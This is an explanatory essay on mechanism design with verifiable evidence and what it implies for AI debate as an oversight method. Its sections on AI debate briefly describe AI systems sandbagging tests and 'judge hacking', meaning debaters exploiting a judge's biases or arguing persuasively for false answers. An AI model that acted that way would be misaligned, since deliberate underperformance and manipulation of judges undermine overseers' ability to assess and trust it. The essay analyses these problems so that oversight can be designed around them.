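# Step-by-step disclosure of evidence in mechanism design, and what it implies for AI debate

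## What problem do evidence mechanisms and AI debate share?

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that starts from a desired result and works out the rules that would bring it about. The people in charge usually lack the facts they need. A court does not know how much damage an accident did, and a ministry does not know which of its departments would make the best use of a grant. The people who do know have reasons to distort the truth. AI debate, a proposal from AI safety research, starts from the same problem, since a person has to supervise a system that knows more than they do. Under the proposal, two such systems argue against each other and the person judges.

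Economists studied this kind of problem well before AI debate existed. In *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, Lipman and Seppi group trials with lobbying, political debates, advertising and fights for control of companies, because in all of them interested parties try to inform a decision-maker whose choice affects them. The decision-maker has little reason to believe an interested party's unsupported claims, but if the party can also prove something, the decision-maker can learn from it despite the party's incentive to lie. How much the decision-maker learns may depend on whether the parties all speak at once or take turns, so that later speakers hear earlier ones before choosing what to show.

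### The planner, the agents and the rules

The *planner* sets the rules, and the *agents* are the informed parties. A *state* is a full description of the relevant facts, including what evidence each agent holds. The planner wants the outcome to fit the state but does not know the true state. A *social choice function* specifies the outcome the planner wants in each state. A *mechanism* is the game the planner sets up, which determines who may speak when and which outcome follows each possible sequence of messages. Much of the theory assumes *complete information*, meaning that every agent knows the state and only the planner does not. This assumption suits a case where two neighbours both watched a fence come down, but it is a poor fit for two experts with separate data.

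In an example from Maskin's (2007) Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety. Their rankings of the fuels also depend on how much weight they put on the future, and they put less weight on it in state 1 than in state 2.

| Choice | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
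|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| Second | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| Third | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| Worst | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants both consumers to get a first or second choice, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Suppose it asks each of them to name the state, acts on their answer if they agree, and tosses a coin if they don't. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always says "state 2", while Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always says "state 1". The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and chooses the right fuel half the time.

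Predictions like this one rely on the idea of a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing strategy alone. The authority could change the naive rule so that, instead of tossing a coin after a disagreement, it fines both consumers more than either could gain from a change of fuel. Two honest reports would then be an equilibrium in state 1, because a consumer who switched alone would cause a disagreement and be fined. Two false reports would also be an equilibrium for the same reason, and they would deliver gas when the authority wants oil. State 2 would also have both equilibria, with false reports again delivering the wrong fuel.

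The altered rule achieves *partial implementation*, which means that in every state, some equilibrium of the game gives the wanted outcome. *Full implementation* is much stricter, because it requires every equilibrium to give that outcome. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, call partial implementation "weak" and point out that it becomes trivial once there are two or more agents and the planner can threaten them with a bad enough outcome.

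The agents may not settle on the honest equilibrium just because it is honest. Maskin's *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design* describes a game in which one equilibrium gives both players a payoff of 9 and the other gives both 1, so they will naturally gravitate to the first. But in state 1 of the energy game, the joint lie gives Alice her favourite fuel and Bob his least favourite, so each of them would like to settle on a different equilibrium. Bad equilibria are also a practical concern. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, describes auctions with equilibria in which the bidders quietly divide up the goods at a very low price, and reports that such collusion has plagued real auctions, including the British electricity market.

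Maskin's solution to the energy problem achieves full implementation. Alice picks a row, top or bottom, and Bob picks a column, left or right. Top left gives oil, top right coal, bottom left nuclear power and bottom right gas. In state 1, Bob does better with left whatever Alice does, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Alice expects this and picks top, because she prefers oil to nuclear power. In state 2, Alice does better with bottom whatever Bob does. Bob expects this and picks right, because he prefers gas to nuclear power. Each state has one equilibrium, which gives the fuel the authority wants in that state, even though the authority doesn't know the state in advance and neither consumer cares what it wants.

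Alice and Bob move at the same time in that game, which makes it a *one-shot mechanism*. In a *staged mechanism*, agents move over several rounds and see some of what happened earlier, and Nash equilibrium then allows some implausible predictions. Suppose Bob moves after Alice and threatens to have them both fined unless she names the state he likes. If she believes him, she complies, he never has to carry out the threat, and neither gains by changing strategy alone. But if she refused, Bob would have no reason to fine himself. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such empty threats by requiring every agent's strategy to be a best reply at every point the game could reach, including points it doesn't reach when everyone follows their strategies. In a game with a last move, the usual way to find such an equilibrium is to work out what the last mover would do and reason backwards.

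### Cheap talk and hard evidence

Maskin's grid works because what Alice and Bob want depends on the state. Many planners deal with people whose preferences are the same in every state. *Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) gives the example of a personal injury trial in which the judge wants compensation to equal the damage. The plaintiff wants more money and the defendant wants to pay less, however large the damage was. If the parties can only talk, they face the same game, with the same equilibria, whether the damage was large or small. The judge's award therefore cannot depend on the actual damage, however the judge designs the questions.

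*Cheap talk* is a message that an agent can send in every state. *Hard evidence* is a message that an agent can send only in certain states, so sending it proves that one of those states holds. Ben-Porath and Lipman illustrate the difference with a man who may or may not be able to play the piano, an example they trace through Lipman and Seppi to Mike Peters. If he can play, he can prove it by performing a piece, but if he can't, he has no way to prove that, because a good pianist could make the same random noises on purpose.

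In the formal model, each state comes with a list of what an agent can prove in it. The pianist's list contains "I can play" and the empty statement that the true state is one of the two possible states. The non-pianist's list contains only the empty statement. Evidence *refutes* a claim if that evidence could not exist when the claim is true. A performance therefore refutes the claim that the man cannot play, but nothing he could do at the keyboard would refute the claim that he can. Ben-Porath and Lipman think this pattern is general, since it is often difficult or impossible to prove a negative.

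What the planner can infer from silence depends on what the man wants. If he is applying for a job as a pianist and declines to play, he very likely can't. If he is trying to get out of performing at a cousin's wedding, the cousin learns nothing from his refusal. The planner can't solve this by ordering him to play, because he can obey in only one of the two states and the planner doesn't know which one holds. Punishing silence would also punish an honest man who can't play. Evidence therefore helps only where it differs between states that call for different outcomes. The theory formalizes this requirement as *measurability*.

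Tests of AI systems have the same one-way form, because a capable system can fail a test deliberately (sandbagging), but a less capable one cannot pass a test beyond its abilities. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) model an AI agent whose designer does not know its abilities. They treat a passed test as a certificate that the agent can withhold but cannot fake.

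An evidence structure satisfies *normality* if each agent can present all of its evidence at once, or a single item that proves as much as all of it together. A litigant who can hand over the whole file satisfies it, but a speaker who holds two documents and has time to read out only one may not. Bull and Watson, drawing on Lipman and Seppi, mention the time limits of a debate as a practical reason why normality might fail.

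### Why would steps ever help?

The *revelation principle*, the best-known simplification in mechanism design, holds that one round of honest reports can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism, which seems to leave no room for staged disclosure. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a short proof, illustrated here with a clerk who replaces the original game. For a given equilibrium of that game, the clerk asks each agent for its private information and then plays, on the agent's behalf, the strategy that an agent with that information would have played. An agent who lies to the clerk gets what it would have got in the original game by imitating an agent with different information. It could not have gained by doing that in equilibrium, so it has no reason to lie to the clerk.

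The length of the original game makes no difference, since the clerk can play ten rounds for an agent as easily as one. The economist Roger Myerson developed the general version of the principle, which explicitly covers mechanisms with several stages. This raises the question of why a planner would use more than one step.

Part of the answer is that the clerk reproduces only one equilibrium. The new game may have others in which the agents all lie to the clerk, as Alice and Bob could under the threat of a fine. *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (2024) describes a case where players always have an incentive to deceive simultaneously, and the bad equilibrium disappears only when one player gets an accurate enough signal about the others. So the revelation principle settles which outcomes can be achieved in some equilibrium (partial implementation), but not which can be guaranteed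 in every equilibrium (full implementation). A staged game might still help by removing bad equilibria that a single round of reports would allow.

Evidence gives a different reason for using several stages, and it applies even to partial implementation. The clerk can speak for an agent but cannot, for example, play the piano to prove that the agent can. Bull and Watson call the decision to show evidence "inalienable" because only the agent can make it, so the mechanism must let the agent decide. In a single round, each agent must therefore choose what to show before it hears anyone else. This does no harm if the agent can show everything. But if it can show only one of two documents, the right choice may depend on which false claim the other side is about to make, so the agent would do better to wait. Bull and Watson prove that a staged mechanism can implement some social choice functions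 that no one-shot mechanism can. They also prove that one round always suffices for partial implementation when normality holds.

Hard evidence alone does not overturn the revelation principle. Bergemann and colleagues derive a version of it for a single AI agent with certificates of the kind described above. According to *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), finding the best mechanism is generally easy when the principle holds and tends to be computationally hard when it does not.

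### AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whichever system said the most useful true thing. The judge may be a human or, in the current form of the idea described by *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a weaker AI model. Each system is trained to maximise its own chance of winning, and one wins only if the other loses. The hope is that a system that gives a bad answer will lose to an opponent that exposes the flaw, so that training favours good answers. This depends on what Irving and colleagues present as an empirical bet, that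 "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

In mechanism design terms, whoever writes the debate protocol is the planner, the correct answer is the desired outcome, and the judge's verdict is part of the rules. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if the answering system is right on almost all questions in every equilibrium, which is full implementation with a small allowance for error.

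The debaters also resemble the parties to the injury trial, because each wants to win whatever the truth is. Ben-Porath and Lipman's argument therefore applies to debate too. If both debaters could say the same things, with the same effect on the judge, whether an answer was true or false, the verdict could not depend on the truth. Irving and colleagues accept this, remarking that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Debate needs something that a debater cannot fake, such as a visible patch of a large image, a passage from a document or a final step simple enough for the judge to check. A merely persuasive argument is weaker evidence than a performance at the piano, since a debater may also find a persuasive argument for a false answer. Researchers call it "judge hacking" when AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases.

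## What can a one-shot mechanism achieve when agents hold evidence?

The best-known limit on one-shot mechanisms comes from Maskin and applies to agents who have no evidence. Suppose the energy authority wants oil in state 1 and some equilibrium there delivers it. Then neither consumer can get an outcome they prefer to oil by changing only their own message. If, for both consumers, every outcome that ranked no higher than oil in state 1 also ranks no higher than oil in state 2, the same messages are an equilibrium in state 2 and still deliver oil. Full implementation then requires the authority to want oil in both states. Under this condition, called *Maskin monotonicity*, the wanted outcome may change between two states only if some other outcome has risen above the old one in at least one agent's ranking. The authority's rule satisfies the condition because coal rises above oil in Alice's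 ranking from state 1 to state 2, and above gas in Bob's ranking from state 2 to state 1. According to Ben-Porath and Lipman, Maskin showed that the condition is necessary and almost sufficient for full implementation in Nash equilibrium.

### Same evidence, same game

In the personal injury trial, the parties have the same preferences in every state, so Maskin monotonicity requires the same award in every state. Without evidence, no mechanism can avoid this, because the game can differ between states only if the agents' preferences do.

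Evidence adds a second way for the games to differ. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2024), in *Direct implementation with evidence*, use the example of a government deciding on a building project that may harm the environment. It wants to approve the project if the threat is low, shrink it if the threat is medium and scrap it if the threat is high. A construction firm and an environmental group both know the threat level. The firm always wants the biggest project it can get and the group always wants the smallest. Their evidence consists of discoveries of damage, which can rule out the milder states:

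| | Threat is low | Threat is medium | Threat is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm can prove | nothing | "at least medium" | "at least medium" and "high" |
| Group can prove | nothing | nothing | "high" |

Eᵢ(s) is the list of things agent i can prove in state s, and f(s) is the outcome the planner wants there. A social choice function f satisfies *measurability* if f(s) = f(s′) whenever Eᵢ(s) = Eᵢ(s′) for every agent i. The government's rule satisfies it because the firm's list is different in each of the three states. If the firm lost its "at least medium" document in the medium state, each agent's list would be the same in the low and medium states, and the government would have to choose the same outcome in both.

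Ben-Porath and Lipman prove that measurability is necessary when preferences do not vary with the state. If each agent has the same evidence in states s and s′, the agents can send the same sequences of messages in both. The planner sees only the messages, so each sequence leads to the same outcome in both states, and the agents rank those outcomes in the same way. The two games are therefore the same, with the same equilibria. If every equilibrium gives f(s) in one state and f(s′) in the other, then f(s) and f(s′) must be equal. This argument does not depend on the number of rounds or the notion of equilibrium, so measurability limits staged mechanisms as much as one-shot ones.

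Measurability is quite a weak requirement on evidence. For any two states with different desired outcomes, somebody must be able to refute one of them when the other is true. Nobody has to be able to prove the true state. For example, the firm can refute "low" when the threat is medium, so it doesn't matter that nobody can refute "medium" when the threat is low.

Measurability also doesn't depend on whether the agent who holds the evidence wants to show it. By showing its document, the firm could lose a full-sized project. If the firm were the only agent, no mechanism could implement the government's rule, because in the medium state the firm could act exactly as it would in the low state and get the project approved. Ben-Porath and Lipman use this argument to show that measurability is not sufficient with a single agent, however large the fines. The planner needs at least one more agent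 who knows the state.

### Paying agents to refute a lie

Ben-Porath and Lipman prove that a one-shot mechanism can fully implement every measurable social choice function when there are at least three agents, the planner can move money between them, and the evidence is normal, meaning that each agent can present all of their evidence at once. The payments can be as small as the planner likes, they always add up to zero, and nobody pays anything in equilibrium.

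To see how the mechanism works, add a local council with no evidence to the project example. The three agents simultaneously send a claim about the state, some evidence, a request for a decision and a whole number. The planner then applies three rules, where ε is a small sum of money:

- If all three claim the same state and present all the evidence they would have in it, the planner takes the decision it wants for that state and nobody pays.
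- If only two of them do this, the planner still follows their claim. If the third agent's evidence refutes that claim, each of the two pays the third agent ε/2.
- In every other case, the agent with the largest number gets the decision it requested, plus ε/2 from each of the others.

Suppose the threat is medium. Honest reports are an equilibrium, because no evidence can refute the truth and so nobody gains by departing from it alone. Now suppose all three claim that the threat is low. None of them would have any evidence in the low state, so staying silent counts as presenting everything. The firm benefits from this lie because it gets the full project. But if the firm alone produces its document, the planner still approves the full project and the firm also collects ε, so the joint lie is not an equilibrium. A joint claim that the threat is high fails because nobody can produce the evidence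 that would exist if it were true.

The general proof works the same way. If all the agents fully support a false claim, each of them must hold all the evidence it would have if the claim were true. By measurability, at least one of them must hold more evidence than that, which it can present to refute the claim and earn a reward. If only two agents agree, either of them can deviate, name the largest number, request the decision that would have been made anyway and receive ε. If the numbers decide the outcome, any agent who loses would rather have named a larger one.

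The planner only needs to know that each agent prefers more money to less, not how any of them rank the decisions. The mechanism still works when agents can forge evidence, provided that forging a piece costs an agent more than ε.

The contest over numbers is harder to accept. Economists call it an *integer game*, and it removes bad equilibria only because it has no equilibrium, as there is no largest whole number. Banerjee and colleagues, following Jackson's 1992 critique, add that the problem gets worse if agents may choose at random. An agent whose opponent might name any whole number has no best reply. The theory therefore doesn't predict how agents would behave if they reached the contest, although the proof relies on it to rule out lies. Some designers use a finite version, a *modulo game*, in which agents pick from a limited list of numbers and a remainder after division determines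 the winner. That game has an equilibrium in which agents pick at random, which the planner doesn't want.

Small payments are also not enough when there are only two agents. In Ben-Porath and Lipman's counterexample, adapted to the project, the threat is either low or medium, each agent values its preferred decision at 1 and the other decision at 0, and every payment must be below ½. Suppose a mechanism approves the project in the low state, as it should. The group then has no strategy that gets the project shrunk at least half the time, because it would gain at least ½ by using it and pay less than that. In the medium state, the firm can copy what it does in the low state, and the group has no new options. The firm can therefore guarantee itself more than the zero it would get from the smaller project, so the mechanism cannot shrink the project in the medium state as the government wants.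 This is also true of staged mechanisms.

### Combining preferences and evidence

Measurability uses only differences in evidence and Maskin monotonicity only differences in preferences. Kartik and Tercieux (2011), in *Implementation with Evidence*, combine the two. They also allow evidence to be costly to produce rather than simply available or unavailable. Let Uᵢ(a, e, s) be agent i's payoff in state s when the planner chooses outcome a and the agent submits evidence e. A social choice function f satisfies *evidence monotonicity* if the planner can assign to each state s a list of evidence e\*(s), one item per agent and each the cheapest that agent could submit there, so that the following holds for every pair of states s and s′. If, for every agent i, every outcome a and every item of evidence e,

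Uᵢ(f(s), e\*ᵢ(s), s) ≥ Uᵢ(a, e, s) implies Uᵢ(f(s), e\*ᵢ(s), s′) ≥ Uᵢ(a, e, s′),

then f(s) = f(s′).

This is Maskin's test, except that each agent ranks combinations of an outcome and the evidence it submits. When the state changes, the wanted outcome may change only if some combination has moved above the old one in at least one agent's ranking. The proof of necessity also carries over. If no combination has moved above the old one, no agent has a new reason to deviate, so the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium in the new state and still produces the old outcome.

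Evidence monotonicity is necessary for full implementation in Nash equilibrium when the planner requires agents to submit only their cheapest evidence in equilibrium. It is also sufficient if there are at least three agents and, in every state and for any given combination, at least two of them would prefer something else. The second condition holds if the planner has a little money to hand out. The mechanism used to prove sufficiency again includes an integer game.

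Small differences in the cost of evidence can be enough to make every social choice function satisfy evidence monotonicity. Suppose each agent submits a statement about the state as its "evidence", and one agent finds lying slightly unpleasant. That agent then always has a reason to replace a false statement with the true one when the switch doesn't affect the outcome. But costs that vary with the state don't always help. Kartik and Tercieux consider an employer who wants to give a job to the ablest worker and pay that worker according to ability. Education costs able workers less but is otherwise useless, so the least costly "evidence" is no education. If everyone's ability falls, education becomes more costly for all of them and nobody acquires a new reason to deviate. The employer's rule therefore fails evidence monotonicity.

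The condition also shows why the reward for refutation matters. Suppose the government in the project example has no money to offer. When the threat is low, some equilibrium must lead it to approve the full project. When the threat is medium, the agents can send the same messages, and the group has no evidence with which to respond differently. The firm has a document, but the government can't persuade the firm to produce it because the firm is already getting its favourite decision. The old equilibrium therefore survives, and the government approves the full project when it wanted a smaller one. The rule is measurable but fails evidence monotonicity. Money solves the problem, because even a firm that has its favourite decision would like to be paid. Kartik and Tercieux show that when agents can present everything at once and the planner can always offer them something better, evidence only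 has to differ between any two states that call for different outcomes and that preferences alone cannot separate.

### Two agents and no integer game

Banerjee and colleagues avoid the integer game and need only two agents. Each agent submits one claim about the state and one item of evidence, which may combine everything the agent has. The planner carries out the decision that fits one designated agent's claim, say the firm's. The rest of the mechanism consists of payments, measured in dollars. They assume that no change of decision is worth more than a dollar to any agent.

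Their design starts by sorting lies according to who could refute them in the true state. An *other-refutable* lie is one that another agent has the evidence to refute. A *self-refutable* lie is one that only the liar could refute. A *nonrefutable* lie is one that nobody can refute. When the threat is medium and the group claims it is low, the lie is other-refutable, because the firm has the document. If the firm makes the same claim, the lie is self-refutable. If either of them claims the threat is high, the lie is nonrefutable.

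One more definition makes the payments easier to follow. An agent *supports* a claim if its evidence proves at least as much as all the evidence it would have if the claim were true. With two agents, the payments are:

| When it applies | Who pays |
|---|---|
| One agent's evidence refutes the other's claim, and not the reverse | The refuted agent pays the other $5 |
| Either agent's evidence fails to support an agent's claim | The agent who made the claim pays the planner $2 |
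| The two claims imply different evidence for a given agent | That agent pays the planner $1 |
| Any claim lacks support from either agent | Both pay the planner up to $1, and less the more states their own evidence rules out |

The mechanism relies heavily on the last payment, which gives agents a reason to show all their evidence whenever something looks wrong. No payment ever makes an agent worse off for showing more.

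Now suppose the threat is medium and the group says "low", perhaps only some of the time. The firm gains by always showing its document, because this costs nothing and sometimes earns $5. Knowing this, the group does better by telling the truth. It gains $5 on the refutation payment, and its possible losses elsewhere total less than $5: under $1 from the decision, $2 for lack of support, $1 for a mismatch and up to $1 from the sliding fine.

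Next, suppose either agent says "high". Neither can produce the evidence that would exist if this were true, so the claim lacks support and the liar pays $2. The sliding fine also leads both agents to show all their evidence, which gives the truth full support. The liar can therefore save $2 by switching to the truth, at a cost of less than $1 from the decision and at most $1 for a mismatch.

That leaves the firm's claim that the threat is low, which only the firm can refute. The group is now telling the truth, and its claim of "medium" implies that the firm has a document. If the firm hides it, the group's claim lacks support and the firm pays the full $1 sliding fine. Showing the document reduces the fine, so the firm shows it. But the firm's claim of "low" implies that the document doesn't exist, while the group's claim implies that it does. This mismatch costs the firm $1, which is more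 than it could gain from the decision, so it tells the truth too.

The mechanism doesn't fine a firm for contradicting itself by saying "low" while showing this document. Such a fine would give a lying firm a reason to hide the document, and the final cross-check works only after the firm has shown it.

Two agents are enough for this mechanism because the planner compares claims with evidence, or compares what two claims imply about one agent's evidence, instead of counting votes. Ben-Porath and Lipman's rules need a third agent because they use two agreeing agents to identify the one who disagrees. The argument also covers *mixed strategies*, in which agents choose between messages at random, because at each step an agent does better by telling the truth than by lying, however often the agents lie. The list of possible messages is finite, so an equilibrium always exists. Banerjee and colleagues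 conclude that, with normal evidence and large enough fines, a one-shot mechanism of this simple form fully implements a social choice function for every set of preferences if and only if the function is measurable.

This result depends on fines, which can be large. An agent could owe $5 for a refuted claim when the decision is worth at most $1 to it. Nobody pays a fine in equilibrium, but agents have to believe that they would if a claim of theirs were refuted. With three or more agents, Banerjee and colleagues can make the fines arbitrarily small by letting the planner use lotteries. Agents send many claims at once, and each claim has only a small chance of determining the decision, so a small fine is enough to discourage each lie.

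### When is the planner's promise worth something?

All these mechanisms depend on a planner that can commit in advance. In the local council example, a firm that disproves a joint claim of "low" still gets the full project, even though the government then has proof that the threat is not low and would prefer to shrink the project. If the firm expected a smaller project, it would withhold the document. Ben-Porath and Lipman list planners with less power to commit as an open question.

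In some other settings, commitment adds nothing. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) studies one informed agent who always wants a higher reward and a planner who wants the reward to fit the facts. Consider a buyer who wants to pay what a used car is worth. Out of every four sellers, two have no inspection report and a car worth $600 on average, one has a good report and a car worth $1,000, and one has a bad report, which the seller can hide, and a car worth $300. If the buyer waits to see what the seller shows, it pays $1,000 for a car with a good report and $500 to a seller who shows nothing, which is the average value of the silent sellers' cars. If the buyer instead commits to prices beforehand, it would like to pay less for the cars with bad reports, but their owners would hide the reports. The best it can do is pay them and the sellers without reports the same amount, and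 if it wants to minimise the average squared error, that amount is again $500.

Hart, Kremer and Perry show that this equivalence holds generally, under conditions that include the agent being able to reveal all its evidence. They select equilibria in which an agent reveals the whole truth if it loses nothing by doing so. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend the idea to several agents, each with private information and evidence about itself. For a class of such problems, they find that the planner does as well without commitment as with it, and gains nothing from randomising. But both results concern the planner's best equilibrium, as in partial implementation. They do not show that a planner could rule out bad equilibria without the promises used in the mechanisms above.

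### What is left for further rounds to do

These results limit what staged mechanisms can add. When preferences don't vary with the state, no mechanism can implement a social choice function that isn't measurable. If the planner can also impose large fines and agents can show all their evidence at once, one round is enough to implement every measurable function with as few as two agents, so more rounds cannot add any. Kartik and Tercieux similarly point out that, under Nash equilibrium, extra rounds don't weaken their own condition unless they effectively change the evidence, for example by letting an agent submit evidence more than once. This exception matters when an agent cannot present everything in a single message, a restriction that Ben-Porath and Lipman's staged mechanism for two or more agents can handle. When agents can present everything at once, the case for steps has to rest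 on advantages other than a wider range of outcomes, such as smaller fines or a game that people find easier to reason through.

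## When does asking one agent for evidence in steps achieve more?

Bull and Watson prove that one round is enough for partial implementation under normality by adding a request for evidence to the revelation principle's mechanism. They ask each agent for a report and all the evidence that someone making that report honestly would have.

Suppose the original game had ten rounds and an agent lies to the clerk. To support the lie, it must hand over all the evidence that an honest agent making the same report would have. It therefore had the evidence to imitate that honest agent through all ten rounds of the original game. In equilibrium, doing so would not have made it better off, so lying to the clerk doesn't either.

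This argument fails when an agent can show only part of its evidence. Showing one document doesn't prove that the agent holds the others, so the clerk may play a strategy for an agent that lacks the documents to play it itself. The clerk's game then allows lies that were impossible in the original game.

### An applicant with two documents

An applicant for a licence may hold document A, document B or both. The planner wants to approve only applicants who hold both, but each applicant has time to show only one. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant and rejection is worth 0.

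No one-shot rule gives the planner what it wants. A qualified applicant has to win approval by showing one of the documents. Whether that document is A or B, an unqualified applicant who holds only that document can send the same message. Fines don't help, because the planner can't tell the two messages apart.

Now let the applicant begin by saying what they hold. If they claim both documents, the planner tosses a coin to decide which one to ask for. It approves the applicant if they produce that document and fines them F if they don't. A qualified applicant always passes. An applicant with one document passes half the time, so for them a claim to hold both is worth

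½ × 1 − ½ × F = ½ − F/2.

This is negative whenever F is above 1, so an unqualified applicant does better to admit the truth and accept rejection. The applicant must make the claim before learning which document the planner will ask for. If the planner always asked for A, everyone who held A would claim to hold both.

Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023), in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, analyse a version of this example and derive a general result for one agent. With large enough fines, random requests can implement any social choice function under which no agent prefers the outcome meant for someone whose evidence it holds in full. The planner could do no better even if agents could present everything at once, so random requests fully make up for the time limit. They also find that whenever normality fails, there are preferences and a goal for which random requests achieve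 what fixed ones cannot.

But the fine may have to be large. Someone who holds nine of the ten documents passes a random request nine times out of ten, so the fine must be more than nine times the value of approval to deter them.

If F is zero, a false claim carries no penalty, so every unqualified applicant claims to hold both documents and is approved half the time. Suppose half of all applicants hold both documents, a quarter hold only A and a quarter hold only B. The planner then wrongly approves half of the unqualified applicants, or a quarter of all applicants. The one-shot rule of approving anyone who shows A would lead to just as many mistakes, so without the fine the coin toss only spreads the mistakes over both unqualified groups.

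An outcome worse than rejection can replace the fine. In another of Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz's examples, the agent values the good outcome at 4, the ordinary one at 3 and the worst one at 0. For the licence, these might be approval, rejection and a ban on applying again. A false claim then leads to approval half the time and a ban half the time, which is worth 2 on average, so the applicant prefers rejection.

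If the planner can't impose a fine or a worse outcome, choosing at random which evidence to request can't prevent every mistake. Let p be the probability that the planner asks for A. An applicant who holds only A is approved with probability p, and one who holds only B with probability 1 − p. The planner wants both probabilities to be zero, but they sum to 1.

### Claim, request, evidence

The licence example has the form that Bull and Watson show to be sufficient in general. They consider games of any length in which each agent shows evidence once, and prove that a planner can replace any such game with three stages:

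1. Each agent privately reports what it knows to the planner.
2. The planner sends each agent a private message, which may depend on all the reports and on chance.
3. All agents show their evidence at the same time.

The reports let the planner base its requests on what the agents claim. From the messages, the agents learn whatever they would have learned in the longer game before choosing their evidence. The last stage is necessary because only the agents can show the evidence.

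The agents never need to show evidence one after another. In Bull and Watson's proof, the planner uses their reports to simulate the longer game. It finds the point at which each agent would have chosen its evidence and tells that agent only that play has reached that point. Each agent then knows as much as it would have known in the longer game, even though all the agents choose at the same time. If several agents show something that doesn't fit their reports, the planner finds the one who would have moved earliest and picks the outcome that would have followed from that agent's choice. As a result, no agent gains a new way to profit from lying.

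When every agent knows the state, Bull and Watson drop the planner's messages and make the agents' reports public, because each agent can then work out what to show. In their example, one of two opposed agents waits to hear which lie the other tells before choosing a document. This shortcut doesn't cover requests that depend on chance. The licence applicant knows the full state, but the rule works only because the planner tosses a coin after the claim and before the evidence.

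The three stages also resolve the puzzle of the revelation principle. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz treat showing evidence as an action instead of a message, and Myerson's 1982 version of the principle already covers such actions. Under that version, the planner can restrict itself to mechanisms in which agents report honestly and then follow a recommendation about what to do. When the action is showing evidence, the recommendation is a request for a particular item. The principle therefore still holds, but the simplest honest mechanism has an extra step between the report and the outcome.

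The same approach extends to evidence that agents can falsify at a cost, such as test scores. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) studies such evidence and reports that Bull later extended the three-stage result to evidence that is moderately costly to produce. The middle stage is still necessary there because the planner may have to choose its requests at random.

This assumes that extra rounds don't let the agent show more in total. If the licence applicant could show one document today and another tomorrow, the planner would ask to see both. Bull and Watson point out that showing documents one after another is equivalent to showing them all together, which restores normality. A planner who can see more rounds of evidence therefore has less need for clever questions. The questions matter when time or cost limits the total evidence the planner can see, no matter how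 long the conversation lasts.

### What are random questions worth without a fine?

*Persuasion and dynamic communication* (Sher, 2014) compares one round of communication with a conversation when the listener can only accept or reject a request. The speaker wants the request accepted in every state. The listener wants to accept it in some states and reject it in others, and tries to minimize the probability of a mistake. In one of Sher's examples, a short job interview, a candidate who stresses leadership may face questions about past projects, and one who stresses analytical skill may have to solve a puzzle. The candidate has to choose what to claim without knowing exactly which question will follow.

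In the staged version, the speaker claims that a particular state is true. The listener either rejects the request immediately or asks for one item of evidence that would exist in the claimed state, and accepts if the speaker produces it. Sher proves that longer conversations do no better under the same limit on evidence.

The best staged rule is the solution to a *linear program*, a problem of minimising a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Let p(z) be the probability of state z and μ(z) the probability of a mistake there. Let β(x, m) be the probability that the listener asks for item m after the speaker claims state x. The listener chooses μ and β, none of which may be negative, to minimise

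Σ p(z) μ(z), summed over all states z,

subject to two constraints for every state x that calls for acceptance and every state y that calls for rejection:

- 1 − μ(x) = Σ β(x, m), summed over the items available in x
- μ(y) ≥ Σ β(x, m), summed over the items available in both x and y

The equation means that an honest speaker in state x wins acceptance unless the listener rejects the claim without asking for anything. The inequality applies to a speaker in state y who falsely claims x. This speaker can produce the requested item only if it also exists in y, and the listener's error in y is at least the chance that the lie succeeds.

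Sher finds the best one-shot rule by adding the constraint that every β must be 0 or 1. The listener then has at most one possible question after each claim. The speaker can predict that question and answer it without waiting, so the listener can simply announce which items it will accept and skip the conversation. Requiring every μ, rather than every β, to be 0 or 1 gives the same smallest error. The staged rule can therefore never do worse than the one-shot rule, and it does better only when the listener gains from asking unpredictable questions.

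The coin toss achieved nothing in the licence example without a fine because only one state there calls for approval. In the program, the planner's expected error is then a weighted average of the errors from three fixed rules: rejecting everyone, always asking for A, and always asking for B. An average cannot be lower than the smallest error in it, so the planner does at least as well by using the best of the three rules.

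When the listener wants to accept in several states, random questions can help. In Sher's example, the speaker knows three digits, each 0 or 1, and can reveal only one. All eight combinations are equally likely, and the listener wants to accept if the number of 1s is even. The best one-shot rule is to accept anyone who reveals a 0. In the best staged rule, the speaker first claims a combination with an even number of 1s, and the listener then asks for one of the three digits at random.

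| True digits | Right decision | Chance of acceptance, one-shot | Chance of acceptance, staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 011, 101, 110 | accept | 1 | 1 |
| 001, 010, 100 | reject | 1 | ⅔ |
| 111 | reject | 0 | ⅔ |

A speaker with an odd number of 1s has to lie about at least one digit, so a random question exposes the lie at least a third of the time. The staged rule makes a mistake two-thirds of the time in the four states with an odd number of 1s, an overall error of about 0.333. The one-shot rule makes a mistake in three of the eight states, an error of 0.375. The gain is small, and the staged rule does worse when the digits are 111, but it never rejects a speaker who deserves acceptance and uses no fine.

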